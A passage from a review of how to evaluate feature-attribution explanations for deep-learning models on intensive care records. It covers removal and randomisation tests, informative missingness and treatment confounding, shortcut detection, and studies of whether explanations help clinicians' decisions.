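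Crabbé and van der Schaar ran a similar experiment on the same data, again with a GRU that predicts death. They replaced the top-ranked cells with each patient's average over the stay. They then compared the new prediction with the original one instead of the true outcome, so the test measures how the network behaves. Replacing the cells that Dynamask ranked highest changed the predictions the most.

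Dynamask's win was close to guaranteed. The comparison used its deletion version, which searches for exactly such shifts. The replacement was a moving average with a window of 48 hours on each side, which covers the whole of a 48-hour record, so the search used nearly the same replacement as the test. The other methods had no chance to adapt to it. The win shows that Dynamask's optimiser works, but a fairer comparison would fit the mask with one replacement and test it with another.

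The shifts in prediction were also too small to change many decisions. Crabbé and van der Schaar report that accuracy against the original predictions stayed high, so most patients remained on the same side of a 50% risk. In the rerun by Jang and colleagues, which replaced 20% of the cells with zeros, 97.4% of patients kept their predicted class under Dynamask and 99.1% under occlusion. Crabbé and van der Schaar take the high accuracy as a sign that the replacement rarely produces a counterfactual patient, but it could also mean that the marked cells were seldom decisive. Accuracy can't distinguish these explanations, because a fall in risk from 0.45 to 0.05 leaves it unchanged, while a fall from 0.51 to 0.49 lowers it.

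All of these tests feed the network altered records unlike those it was trained on. Remove-and-retrain tests avoid this by also removing the top-ranked cells from the training data, training a new network and measuring how much worse it predicts. The new network trains only on altered records, so the gaps are normal input for it. But it can also learn to use whatever variables it is given, which limited Ho and colleagues' retraining test too. Remove-and-retrain tests are therefore better evidence about the data than about a particular network.

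*GARLIC* (2026), a graph-based model for intensive care records, adapts this approach. The test keeps the half of the measurements that the model scores highest, hides the rest and checks whether performance stays equivalent to that on the full record, within margins of 5% for the AUROC and 10% for the area under the precision-recall curve. It also hides measurements at random for comparison, which is essential because hospital data contain so many repeated and correlated values that an arbitrary half might predict nearly as well.

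Removal scores can also make explanations of one outcome look better than they are relative to another. *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (2025) compared removal scores with known answers on simple simulated series. The two often gave opposite results about which class a method explained better, so a removal score is not a substitute for a known answer, even in a simple setting. The experiments covered single-variable series, two kinds of network and three general-purpose methods, and they don't show how large the effect is in hospital data. If a model predicts death for 10% of patients, its explanations could have a good average removal score even though those for the 10% are poor.

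### When effects cancel

Most removal tests hide all the top-ranked cells at once. Jang and colleagues argue that this penalises methods that find evidence both for and against a prediction. Suppose a model gives a patient a risk of 0.50. A high lactate adds 0.30 to the risk, good urine output subtracts 0.30, and temperature and sodium add 0.05 each. One method correctly ranks lactate and urine output highest, and another ranks temperature and sodium highest. Hiding lactate and urine output together leaves the risk at 0.50, while hiding temperature and sodium lowers it to 0.40, so the test favours the second method.

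| Cells hidden | Risk after hiding one | Risk after hiding both | Net change | Sum of the two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lactate, then urine output | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Temperature, then sodium | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The worse method ranks higher on net change. A method that produces signed scores can also rank higher by listing only the cells that raise the risk. For example, lactate and temperature together would give a net change of 0.35.

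The result of a masking test can depend on how the cells are ranked. Jang and colleagues took one set of integrated gradients scores for a GRU that predicts death in MIMIC-III and hid the top 10% of cells. When they ranked cells by signed score, 85.5% of patients kept their predicted class, which was lower, and therefore better, than the result for any recent mask method in that comparison. When they ranked cells by the absolute size of the same scores, 97.4% kept it.

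Their alternative, the cumulative prediction difference (CPD), hides cells one at a time and adds up the changes:

$$\mathrm{CPD}(x) = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \big\lVert F(x_k^{\uparrow}) - F(x_{k+1}^{\uparrow}) \big\rVert_1.$$

Here $x_k^{\uparrow}$ is the record without its $k$ highest-scored cells, and $F$ gives the probabilities of both outcomes, so each change in risk counts twice. In the example, the first method would score 1.20 and the second 0.20. A companion measure removes the lowest-scored cells first, which should change the prediction little.

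The new measure reorders the methods. In this table, a lower share of unchanged classes and a higher CPD are better.

| Method | Patients with the same predicted class, 20% of cells hidden | CPD, 50 cells |
|---|---|---|
| ContraLSP | 92.1% | 0.013 |
| ExtremalMask | 93.2% | 0.204 |
| Dynamask | 97.4% | 0.052 |
| FIT | 99.1% | 0.015 |
| Integrated gradients, by absolute size | 97.4% | 0.342 |
| TIMING | 97.5% | 0.366 |

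ContraLSP, a mask method that replaces values with contrasting ones, scores best in one column and worst in the other. Integrated gradients shrinks the whole record at once, which leaves the relations between hours intact. TIMING, the same paper's new method, shrinks only randomly chosen stretches and keeps the rest at their real values. It improves on integrated gradients by 0.024, about the size of the standard error, and its scores no longer add up to the change in the prediction.

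The CPD also has weaknesses. Jang and colleagues warn that a signed method can inflate its score by alternating between cells that raise and lower the risk. The measure also adds up every change in the output, so a network that reacts erratically to unusual records gives high totals. In addition, integrated gradients measures importance against a baseline of zero, the same value the test substitutes for hidden cells. When the researchers hid 10% of the cells and replaced them with patient averages instead of zeros, TIMING and GradSHAP tied at 0.250 and integrated gradients scored 0.243. ExtremalMask was still well behind at 0.154, so its deficit doesn't depend on the use of zeros.

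Whether cancellation is a flaw depends on the purpose of the explanation. A doctor who wants to know why a risk is high needs the cells that raise it, so a test that rewards listing only those cells is reasonable for that purpose. But it is unfair to compare one method's list of risk-raising cells with another method's list of all influential cells.

### Five newer models and a severity score

In 2026, Yeo and colleagues published a broad comparison on hospital data. They trained five models on 48-hour records from MIMIC-III (28,626 stays) and MIMIC-IV (46,140 stays) to predict death in hospital, readmission within 30 days and stays longer than a week. To measure faithfulness, they hid between 10% and 50% of the measurements, starting with the highest-scored, and summarised the change in the prediction in one number. They replaced each hidden measurement with the patient's nearest recorded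 value of the same variable.

They measured plausibility with the SOFA score, which rates six organ systems from 0 (normal) to 4 (severe failure). For example, creatinine above 1.2 mg/dL gives at least 1 point for the kidneys. Their AUROC is the probability that a measurement with a SOFA rating above zero gets a higher importance score than one rated zero. The ranges below cover the five models.

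| Method | Faithfulness | Agreement with organ failure (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| TI-SAE | 0.016 to 0.097 | 0.536 to 0.614 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.031 to 0.067 | 0.545 to 0.596 |
| WinIT | 0.020 to 0.032 | 0.565 to 0.621 |
| Dynamask | 0.012 to 0.034 | 0.493 to 0.510 |
| Random scores | 0.002 to 0.007 | 0.502 |

Dynamask was better than random scores at finding cells that move the prediction (faithfulness), but it was usually well behind integrated gradients, and its agreement with SOFA organ failure scores was no better than chance. Although WinIT agreed with SOFA about as well as any method, on most models its faithfulness was around half that of integrated gradients or less.

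TI-SAE, Yeo and colleagues' own method, learns recurring patterns from a network's internal activity and then selects the patterns behind each prediction. They train the selection step to reproduce the prediction from the chosen patterns and to change it when those patterns are missing. Like Dynamask in 2021, the method scores better because its training is close to what the faithfulness test measures. When they ranked the patterns by how active they were instead, the scores fell to between 0.006 and 0.037.

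Dynamask's low scores don't transfer directly to recurrent networks, because none of the five models is a GRU or LSTM. The models also read lists of events, whereas Dynamask expects a full table, so Yeo and colleagues adapted it by fading each event's internal representation in and out. At intermediate weights, the faded representation corresponds to no real measurement. They fitted masks that cover 10%, 20%, 30% and 50% of cells and kept the one with the lowest prediction error. If that error is the one that remains when the model sees only the marked cells, the 50% mask would usually be chosen. A mask that gives half the cells a weight near 1 hardly ranks them, and the test depends on that ranking because it starts with the top 10%.

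The way measurements were hidden also affected the scores. When Yeo and colleagues deleted events instead of replacing their values, Dynamask scored 0.252 on the transformer STraTS, two and a half times the next method's score. In the main test, its reported average on STraTS is 0.034, which doesn't match the paper's results for individual tasks. For predicting death, Dynamask scored 0.033 on MIMIC-III and 0.204 on MIMIC-IV, and for readmission it scored 0.085 and 0.116. Even if both scores for length of stay were zero, the average would be 0.073, which would make Dynamask about as good as the best method on that model (0.071). The scores on the other four models don't have this problem.

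FIT and WinIT also needed changes. Both normally use a second network to generate replacement values, but Yeo and colleagues report versions that delete events instead, because deletion worked best. TimeX, TimeX++ and ExtremalMask performed near chance after adaptation, so Yeo and colleagues leave them out of the main comparison. These failures are stronger evidence about the difficulty of moving a method from dense tables to sparse events than about how well the methods explain a GRU.

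The SOFA rating is a rough stand-in for clinical relevance, as Yeo and colleagues acknowledge. It rates each organ separately, ignores trends, and leaves out heart rate and lactate, so a pulse of 160 apparently counts as unimportant. Using it also assumes that a good explanation points to severe values. About 86% of the patients survived, and for someone at low risk the network may rely mainly on reassuring measurements. A faithful explanation of that prediction would mark normal values and score below chance. An AUROC of 0.50 therefore means that a clinician would find no more signs of organ failure among Dynamask's top cells than among cells chosen at random, but it doesn't prove that the masks misrepresent what the network used.

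### Scrambling the network

Some explanations barely depend on the network. A method that scored each measurement by its distance from the population average would highlight high lactates and low blood pressures, which would look sensible to a doctor, but it would give the same scores for a trained network and a useless one. A sanity check from work on images tests for this fault by replacing the network's weights with random numbers, a few layers at a time, and comparing the new explanations with the originals. If they still rank the inputs similarly once all the weights are random, the original explanations didn't reflect what the network had learned.

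Tonekaboni and colleagues ran this check on FIT. They measured the rank correlation between the scores for the original network and those for increasingly randomised versions, and report that FIT passed. The check matters for FIT because it relies on a second network, the generator, which learns how patients' measurements usually develop. The generator stays the same when the predictor changes, so it could in principle dominate the scores. It does affect their quality, since on simulated data FIT's AUROC was 0.72 with the generator and 0.53 when FIT carried the last value forward instead.

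Passing the check doesn't show that a method describes the model correctly, because random scores also pass. They differ from one run to the next, whatever happens to the network. The check can still expose a method that ignores the model.

Mask methods have a particular reason to undergo a randomisation test. Dynamask's size penalty pushes a fixed share of the weights towards 1, so the method would return a tidy mask even for a network that gave every patient the same risk. Crabbé and van der Schaar didn't run a randomisation test, and suggested designing more sophisticated consistency tests for time series as future work. A hospital could run a simpler version by fitting masks to the working model and to an untrained copy, then counting how many of the top 20 cells coincide.

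### Do repeated runs and different methods agree?

An explanation that changes when nothing important has changed is hard to trust, even if it does well on average. *A Self-explainable Model of Long Time Series* (2025) measures stability by training its model with five random seeds, hiding the 15% of inputs that each version scores highest, and dividing the standard deviation of the falls in AUROC by their mean. Lower is better, and three runs with falls of 0.08, 0.10 and 0.12 would give 0.2. This measures how much the falls vary, but not whether the runs mark the same inputs. Two runs could mark entirely different hours and still get the best possible result, zero, if their falls were equal.

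Yeo and colleagues compared the marked items directly for their own method, and the results were less reassuring. When they kept the learned patterns fixed and retrained only the selection step, about 53 of the 64 patterns selected for a patient were the same in two runs, and the faithfulness score hardly changed (0.151 ± 0.008). When they retrained everything, the agreement between rankings fell to 0.40, where 1 is perfect agreement and random rankings score 0.07. They didn't report the same test for Dynamask, FIT or the other methods, so their results don't show whether the alternatives are more stable.

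Masks also vary with the choice of replacement value. On the state benchmark, Crabbé and van der Schaar fitted masks to the same 100 series with three replacements: a blur, a moving average, and an average of past values only. The masks agreed on 80% to 85% of cells. Two random masks that each mark a third of the cells would agree on 56%, mostly on cells that neither marks. If the fitted masks also mark a third each, they share about 70% to 78% of their marked cells, so roughly one marked cell in four depends on the choice of replacement, a setting that a clinician would never see.

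Two studies of Dynamask also give different impressions of where its marks fall. In example patients from MIMIC-III, Crabbé and van der Schaar found that it marked mostly the later hours, which they considered natural for a network with a short memory. Leung and colleagues found its marks spread fairly evenly over the stay. The two teams trained different networks, so both observations may be accurate.

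Two methods can disagree without either being wrong. If the network needs only one of two blood pressure readings, one method may mark the systolic and another the diastolic. Both would then score poorly on a removal test, because hiding one reading leaves the other available. Researchers could therefore hide both methods' cells together, as well as each method's cells separately, before deciding which method to believe.

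## Does a highly ranked variable say something about the patient or about the care given?

A mask can mislead a doctor even when it describes the network correctly. Hospital records reflect both the patient's condition and the staff's response to it, and a network trained to predict death will use both. If the network predicts a higher risk because somebody ordered a lactate test at 4 am, a faithful mask will mark lactate as important, and the doctor will probably take that as a finding about the patient's blood.

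### What staff chose to measure

Missing data are informative when the absence of a value reveals something about the patient. *MILM* (2026), a study of language models on clinical time series, extends the idea to informative sampling, where the timing of measurements is also revealing. For example, laboratory tests may become more frequent because a patient is getting worse. In *Hidden in plain sight* (2014), Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues studied 10,000 patients who had received anaesthetic care. They found that severely ill patients, in class 4 of a standard health scale, had laboratory results on five times as many days as healthy patients in class 1.

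*Modeling Missing Data in Clinical Time Series with RNNs* (Lipton, Kale and Wetzel, 2016) tested how much a recurrent network can learn from such patterns. It used 10,401 stays in the Los Angeles children's intensive care unit that Ho and colleagues later studied, and trained LSTMs to recognise 128 diagnoses from hourly values of 13 variables.

| Inputs to the LSTM | Average AUC over the diagnoses |
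|---|---|
| Measurements, gaps set to zero | 0.813 |
| Measurements, gaps forward-filled | 0.806 |
| Gaps set to zero, plus missingness indicators | 0.825 |
| Gaps forward-filled, plus missingness indicators | 0.821 |
| Missingness indicators only | 0.783 |

The last network received only indicators of which variables staff had recorded in each hour, without the measured values, yet its AUC gain over chance (0.5) was 87% of the best network's. For diabetic ketoacidosis, the indicators alone gave an AUC of 0.991. For children on dialysis, they did better than the measurements alone (0.904 against 0.855), though the test set contained only about 25 such children.

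Leaving out the missing-data indicators doesn't remove the information about which values were measured. The LSTM did better when missing values were filled with zeros than when they were forward-filled, while the simpler models did better with forward filling. Lipton and colleagues suspect that the LSTM had learned to recognise exact zeros as missing measurements. With forward filling, it could recognise exact repeats instead.

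The timing of a test can predict an outcome better than its result. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, studied 272 kinds of laboratory test in 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals. For each test, they compared a model that used the results with one that used the hour, the weekday and the time since the previous test. Timing predicted three-year survival better for 118 of the 174 tests where either kind of information helped. Of patients with a normal white blood cell count at 4 am, 85.4% survived, compared with 91.4% of those with an abnormally high count at 4 pm. Doctors rarely order this test in the middle of the night unless they think a patient is ill.

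The figures come from hospital patients of every kind, so they may not apply to intensive care, where staff take blood at all hours. But similar confusion has occurred there. According to the review *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine* (2024), researchers first attributed a daily rhythm in critically ill patients' glucose to the body clock, but later work traced at least part of it to more frequent sampling of sicker patients.

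Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, left out test results. They trained networks on 42.9 million admissions using demographics, information available at admission and the first day's billing charges, which record what staff ordered but not what they found. The AUC for death in hospital was 0.89, compared with 0.95 for published models that used full records. The comparison is loose because those models came from two other hospitals and had a complete 24 hours of data.

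Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues describe how such a model could confuse a clinician. A doctor suspects a dangerous condition and orders a test, which comes back normal. The doctor rules the condition out, but the model still predicts a high risk because the doctor ordered the test. A mask that marked the test would correctly show what the model relied on, but the doctor would look for something wrong with the normal result.

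But networks don't always rely on these patterns. *A Statistical Approach for Modeling Irregular Multivariate Time Series with Missing Observations* (2026) reports that missingness alone predicted sepsis well but was not a powerful predictor in MIMIC-III or the PhysioNet 2012 data. The patterns also vary between hospitals, because they partly reflect local practice.

Even for sepsis the evidence is mixed. In the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), computer scientist Jenna Wiens suspects that a sepsis model sold by Epic, a maker of hospital record systems, picks up clinicians' suspicions from the data. For example, patients get blood cultures and antibiotics only once they show symptoms. Epic replied in Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* that hospitals using the model had reported fewer deaths and faster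 treatment. Both could be true, since a model that reflects a doctor's suspicion may still speed up treatment.

*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) tested whether a model relied on staff's orders by scoring only the predictions made before they ordered blood cultures and intravenous antibiotics. The AUC fell slightly for one definition of sepsis and did not fall for two others, so the model evidently had information beyond those orders.

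### A lactate that nobody measured again

Suppose a patient's lactate is 6 at hour 3 of a 48-hour stay and is not measured again. Forward filling copies the 6 into the 45 later hours. Which cells a mask marks then depends on the input table, the type of mask and how the network uses lactate. The examples below are for a prediction at hour 48, with hidden values replaced by zero.

| What the network uses | Preservation mask, table of values | Deletion mask, table of values | Learned Binary Mask, table of changes |
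|---|---|---|---|
| The latest lactate | hour 48 | hour 48 | hour 3 |
| The highest lactate of the stay | any one hour from 3 to 48 | all 46 hours from 3 to 48 | hour 3 |

Each mask is correct for its network, and every mark goes back to the same blood sample. But a doctor who sees a mark at hour 48 may assume the result is recent. Showing the missingness indicators beside the mask would make clear that the value is 45 hours old.

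Hiding only some of the copied values adds changes to the record that never happened. If a mask replaces hours 20 to 25 with the population average, the lactate seems to drop at hour 20 and return to 6 at hour 26. A network that has learned that exact repeats mean "not measured" may treat these jumps as two new test results. Part of the change in predicted risk would then come from tests that were never done.

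The table of changes avoids this because the copies become zeros, which Learned Binary Masks never mark. But if staff repeated the test and got exactly 6 again, that result would also become a zero. Ho and colleagues interpret the lack of a new measurement as a sign that staff considered the patient stable. That is often right, but neither the network nor the mask can distinguish a confirmed value from one nobody checked.

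Rahman and colleagues built a recurrent network that reduces the influence of old values. Each variable has its own hidden state, which fades towards a baseline between measurements:

$$\hat{h}_t = \mu_t + (h_t - \mu_t)\,e^{-\gamma_t}.$$

Here $h_t$ is the state before fading, $\mu_t$ is the baseline, and the rate $\gamma_t$ depends on the time since the last measurement. A state of 0.8 with a baseline of 0.1 and a rate of 0.5 fades to 0.52 in one step. Each variable's contribution to the prediction is its state times a fixed weight, so a plot of contributions over time shows the fading. A clinician could still misread the plot, because lactate's contribution falls as the hours pass even if the patient is no better.

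### Antibiotics and other things staff did

Five antibiotics ranked among the top variables for children with sepsis, and Ho and colleagues concede that prescribing habits may explain this. The way they calculate the ranking makes that explanation likely. Suppose a mask marks half of all changes in an antibiotic's dose, whatever the child's illness. If children with sepsis have four such changes in 48 hours and other children have one, the antibiotic's average scores are 0.042 and 0.010. The antibiotic then looks four times as important in sepsis, although the network responds to a dose change the same way in both groups.

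Ho and colleagues suggest comparing the rankings with how often staff measured or gave each variable, but they leave this for future work. The check would also be useful for laboratory values, since a recorded value can change only when staff repeat the test.

Most of the top variables for the whole unit were measurements of the child, not treatments, which Ho and colleagues find reassuring. However, some of their 398 inputs record decisions by staff, such as chest X-rays, brain scans and blood cultures. One of the top variables for sepsis, "Central Venous Pressure/Line Present", seems to combine a reading from the child with the presence of the catheter used to take it, so its high rank could reflect either one.

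Leaving out treatments may reduce accuracy only slightly. Ho and colleagues cite earlier work in which a model's AUC hardly fell without drugs and interventions. But Lipton and colleagues point out that physiological measurements also reflect treatment, since a normal blood pressure may be normal only because of a drug. They also argue that removing all information about care may be undesirable, because doctors themselves use the tests ordered in a patient's chart to infer what their colleagues suspected.

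### Why a ranked variable is not a treatment target

Suppose a drug reduces every patient's risk of death by a fifth. Doctors give it to 90% of severely ill patients and 10% of mildly ill ones, and the record doesn't show how ill a patient looked.

| | Patients | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Given the drug: 1,800 severe, 800 mild | 2,600 | 752 | 29% |
| Not given the drug: 200 severe, 7,200 mild | 7,400 | 460 | 6% |
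| The 2,600 treated patients, had doctors withheld the drug | 2,600 | 940 | 36% |

A network whose only input is whether a patient received the drug will predict a 29% risk of death for treated patients and 6% for the rest. Masking this input lowers a treated patient's predicted risk by 23 percentage points, so a mask will mark the drug as important. But withholding the drug from these patients would raise their death rate by 7 points, so a doctor who concluded from the mask that the drug causes death and withheld it would do harm.

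A ranking can be just as misleading when a variable lowers the predicted risk. Lipton and colleagues describe a pneumonia model that gave patients with asthma a lower risk of death. These patients did better because hospitals treated them more aggressively. If doctors had used the model to choose whom to treat less intensively, they would have taken away the care that produced the good results.

In *Time-Updated Prognostic Modeling in ICU Patients with Documented Coma or Unresponsiveness* (2026), respiratory support dominated the Shapley ranking, and more support went with a higher predicted risk of death. This clearly doesn't mean that doctors should withdraw ventilation, but it is easier to mistake a laboratory value for a cause. Agniel and colleagues note that in an infection, the bacteria cause the illness, and the raised white blood cell count is only a sign of it. Lowering the count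 would not cure the patient.

Ho and colleagues hope that their explanations can guide treatment. Their example is "blood pressure is important, therefore administer a therapy to optimize blood pressure". The mask provides only the first half of that sentence, and the second half relies on what doctors already know about low blood pressure. Ho and colleagues also acknowledge that a mask that marks a 10-beat fall in heart rate doesn't show what the network would predict after a rise of 30. Even a method that did show this would describe the network's response to a different number on the chart, which may not match a patient's response to a drug that changes their heart rate.

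### Finding shortcuts on purpose

A ranking full of treatments and test orders can be a useful warning for developers. Grout, Gupta and colleagues (2024) give an example in *Predicting disease onset from electronic health records for population health management*. They trained recurrent models (GRUs) on the records of millions of Americans to predict several diseases, including high blood pressure, up to three years ahead. They then summed the Shapley scores over 5,000 patients per disease and showed the top variables to a clinician.

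In Grout and colleagues' network, drugs for high blood pressure ranked highly. Patients who took them without a recorded diagnosis probably already had the condition, so the network was partly recognising treated illness instead of predicting new illness. A team that checked only the AUC would probably have missed this fault, because the test data included the same kind of patient. Grout and colleagues removed these patients and retrained the network, and the final version had an AUC of 0.920. They also caution that Shapley values cannot identify causes.

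In a study of children's respiratory disease in India, *A leakage-controlled and SHAP driven machine learning framework* (2026), one input had unusually high Shapley scores because it contained phrases such as "wheeze present", which nearly gave away the diagnosis. The researchers dropped it but warn that Shapley scores can't rule out other leaks.

Both faults were easy to recognise once they appeared in a list. A test order is harder to spot because it is listed under the test's name, and a clinician who sees "lactate" near the top has no reason to object. Redundancy can also hide a shortcut. If the indicators, exact repeats and drug doses all reflect staff concern, masking any one of them may barely change the prediction.

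Developers can check for these shortcuts by training a second network on the missingness indicators alone, as Lipton and colleagues did. If it predicts almost as well as the full model, the measured values may add little. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* (2026) includes control analyses of this kind, because the model still had partial access to the testing pattern after the gaps were filled with estimated values.

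A mask can also test a network already in use, if the mask treats each value and its indicator as separate inputs. Suppose the predicted risk is 0.60 for a patient with a high lactate. Replacing the lactate values with normal ones, but not changing the indicators, lowers the risk to 0.55. Restoring the values and setting the indicators to "not measured" lowers it to 0.35. The network would then be responding mostly to the fact that somebody ordered the test. The altered records are unusual, so the exact numbers are unreliable, but a gap this large would justify retraining the network without the indicators to see whether it still predicts well.

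## Should clinicians trust these explanations?

Developers can test a network for shortcuts before a hospital starts using it, but a doctor on the ward has only the predicted risk and the explanation on the screen, and often a few minutes to decide what to do. Doctors say they want explanations, but in controlled studies explanations have mostly added little to the effect of the prediction itself and have not reliably helped doctors reject bad advice.

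### What clinicians ask for

In *What Clinicians Want* (2019), Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues interviewed ten clinicians at a children's hospital in Toronto, six from intensive care and four from the emergency department. Each interview lasted 45 to 60 minutes. The researchers asked the intensive care clinicians to imagine an alarm warning of imminent cardiac arrest in a patient they had not been worried about. They asked the emergency clinicians to imagine a model that put a patient who looked well into a high-risk category.

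The clinicians wanted explanations mainly to justify their decisions to patients and colleagues. They asked which variables lay behind a prediction, both for the patient in front of them and for patients in general, so that they could compare them with their own judgement. They accepted a wrong prediction if they could see the reason, for example that the model had no data on part of the patient's history. Accuracy figures mattered when they first considered a tool, but whether they kept using it depended on how often it had been right about their own patients.

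The clinicians also asked for a measure of certainty with each prediction. They suggested a model could report only predictions with very high certainty, because staff already receive more alarms than they can attend to. In intensive care, they wanted to see which changes in the patient had led to the prediction. They liked the idea of seeing past patients with similar records for diagnosis, but not for urgent decisions. One senior intensive care clinician wanted to know the model's equation and weights, but thought too much of this detail would not help.

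Tonekaboni and colleagues used the interviews to derive three tests for an explanation. It should suit the setting. Age may affect the model's prediction, for example, but marking it is useless if the doctor would do the same for a patient of any age. The explanation should also help the clinician act, such as by checking on the patient or ordering a test. Finally, it should be consistent, changing when the prediction changes but not when only the model's design changes.

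Masks meet the first request because they list variables and hours, but they do less well on the others. A mask can mark more variables than a doctor can act on, as Learned Binary Masks did, and it includes no measure of certainty. Three of the Toronto researchers later helped develop FIT, which comes closer to what the intensive care clinicians wanted because it scores the latest change in the prediction. *Failure Modes of Time Series Interpretability Algorithms for Critical Care Applications* shows differences between adjacent maps, so consistency is also in doubt.

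The interviews show what clinicians believe would help them. Most of the ten clinicians already knew about machine learning in medicine, all worked at the same hospital, and none was using the tools they discussed.

### When clinicians judge real explanations

Nigo, Rasmy and colleagues (2024), in *Deep learning model for personalized prediction of positive MRSA culture*, trained a GRU on hospital records from Houston to predict whether, within two weeks, a patient's cultures will grow MRSA, a bacterium that resists most antibiotics in the penicillin family. Its AUC was 0.911, against 0.892 for boosted decision trees and 0.857 for logistic regression. The researchers used integrated gradients to score each event in a patient's record, such as a diagnosis or a drug, and reviewed the scores for ten patients without a comparison group.

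Across the Houston patients, diagnoses such as abscesses and boils had high scores, which makes medical sense, but the scores for earlier antibiotics were hard to interpret clinically. Nigo and colleagues urge caution because an event with a high score may be a proxy for something else. For example, if the network had learned to associate one antibiotic with a long history of hospital stays, a high score for that drug would be accurate but still puzzling to a clinician.

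A doctor using this model has to decide whether a patient can do without vancomycin, the usual drug against MRSA. The scores do little to support that decision. The model's test results support it better, since 98.6% of the 6,975 cases it classed as low risk had no MRSA. In 1,505 of those low-risk cases, doctors had given drugs aimed at MRSA to patients whose cultures did not grow it.

Yeo and colleagues asked four specialist clinicians, each with at least ten years' experience, to compare 50 pairs of short explanations of patients' predicted risk of death. A language model wrote both explanations in each pair. One was based on the five most important patterns from TI-SAE, the researchers' own method, and the other on the 75 cells that integrated gradients ranked highest. The table gives the clinicians' majority votes.

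| Which explanation was better at... | TI-SAE | Integrated gradients | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| identifying clinical concepts | 39 | 4 | 7 |
| helping to decide the next steps | 23 | 9 | 18 |
| conveying its source analysis faithfully | 4 | 4 | 42 |

The specialists checked whether each text matched the analysis it came from, but they couldn't check that analysis against the network. The ties on faithfulness therefore don't show that the two methods describe the network equally well. The specialists also judged the pairs very differently. One called 45 of the 50 a tie, another called none a tie, and agreement on individual pairs was slightly worse than chance.

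TI-SAE's lead on clinical concepts came largely from its labels, such as "Progressive AKI" (worsening kidney injury), which a language model wrote in advance. When the researchers removed the labels and had another language model judge the explanations, TI-SAE won 24 comparisons and lost 23. The model that wrote the explanations also received the patient's full table of values. Yeo and colleagues acknowledge that a model with this much medical knowledge can write a fluent explanation from any source.

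In one example, the network predicts a risk of 64.6% for a patient. The text written from its attention weights begins with a temperature of 36.06°C at hour 47. The text written from TI-SAE begins with temperatures of 35.3 to 35.5°C early in the stay, then adds low urine output and acidic blood. Both describe the temperatures as hypothermia, though that term usually means a body temperature below 35°C. Either text would satisfy most readers, but the two give different main reasons for the same prediction.

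### Why a sensible explanation can be wrong

A clinician can judge whether an explanation is plausible but can't see whether it is faithful. The two can come apart in either direction:

| What the network uses | What the mask marks | Faithful? | Clinician's likely reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling blood pressure | Falling blood pressure | Yes | Accepts it |
| Falling blood pressure | A normal sodium value | No | Objects |
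| The fact that staff ordered a lactate test at 4 am | The test order | Yes | Objects |
| The fact that staff ordered a lactate test at 4 am | The high lactate result | No | Accepts it |

Clinicians can tell good masks from bad ones in the first two rows, where the network relies on sensible evidence. In the last two rows, where it does not, they misjudge both masks. To know which rows apply, they would already have to know what evidence the network uses.

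Choosing a method by asking clinicians can favour an unfaithful one. For example, a network might rely on vital signs and laboratory values for 80 patients out of 100 and on staff's test orders for the other 20. A faithful mask would look odd to clinicians for those 20. A method that ignores the network and marks the most abnormal values would look sensible for nearly all 100. A panel would probably prefer that method, and nobody would notice that the network relied on test orders for 20 patients. WinIT showed a milder form of this problem in Yeo and colleagues' tests, where it agreed well with the organ-failure scale but was less faithful than integrated gradients.

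Clinicians' objections are still valuable, but a mask can look odd because of a fault in the network or a fault in the mask itself. If researchers first show that hiding the marked inputs changes the network's prediction, and that randomizing its weights changes the mask, an objection is more likely to reveal a fault in the network. If they ask clinicians before running these checks, they may discard a mask that would have exposed such a fault.

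### Do explanations improve decisions?

Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, tested explanations on 86 intensive care doctors. Each doctor prescribed fluid and a vasopressor for 16 patients with sepsis, presented on a computer. Some cases came with no extra information, some with the doses other doctors had chosen, some with the dose an AI system recommended, and the rest with that recommendation and a simple explanation of which variables had mattered most. The AI system had learned from 17,083 patients in MIMIC-III.

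| Extra information | Average shift in fluid dose, ml/h | p-value | Average shift in vasopressor dose, µg/kg/min | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.872 | 0.04 | 0.201 |
| AI recommendation | 90 | 0.002 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| AI recommendation with explanation | 85 | 0.007 | 0.05 | 0.002 |

The dose shifts are absolute distances from the doses that doctors chose without extra information, so they include ordinary differences between doctors. The AI recommendation changed the doses, but adding an explanation did not change them further. The doctors rated the explanations at about 2 out of 5 for usefulness, and a doctor's rating did not predict how closely that doctor followed the explained advice. Doctors took 83 seconds on average for a case with an explanation and 79 for a case with only the recommendation. This difference was not significant, so they may not have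 spent long on the explanations. Several commented that the listed variables made no physiological sense.

This experiment can't show whether the advice improved care, because nobody knows the correct dose for these patients. More influence isn't necessarily better, because an explanation that persuades doctors to follow advice helps when the advice is right but does harm when it is wrong. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's answer without looking for contrary evidence.

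Jabbour and colleagues tested how accurate and biased models affect clinicians' diagnoses in a randomised study published in *JAMA* in 2023. They gave 457 hospital clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and asked how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were. Without help, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. Predictions from an accurate model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points when a heat map showed which parts of the X-ray the model had used. Predictions from deliberately biased models, which relied on irrelevant traits such as a patient's age or body weight, lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without heat maps and by 9.1 points with them. That difference was not statistically significant, so the heat maps did not reliably help clinicians recognise that the models were biased.

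Studies that test only correct advice can't detect this problem. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) reports a benefit, but its cases included only correct diagnostic advice, so anything that made people agree with the computer more often would have raised their accuracy. The researchers acknowledge this limit and recommend that later studies include different types of AI errors.

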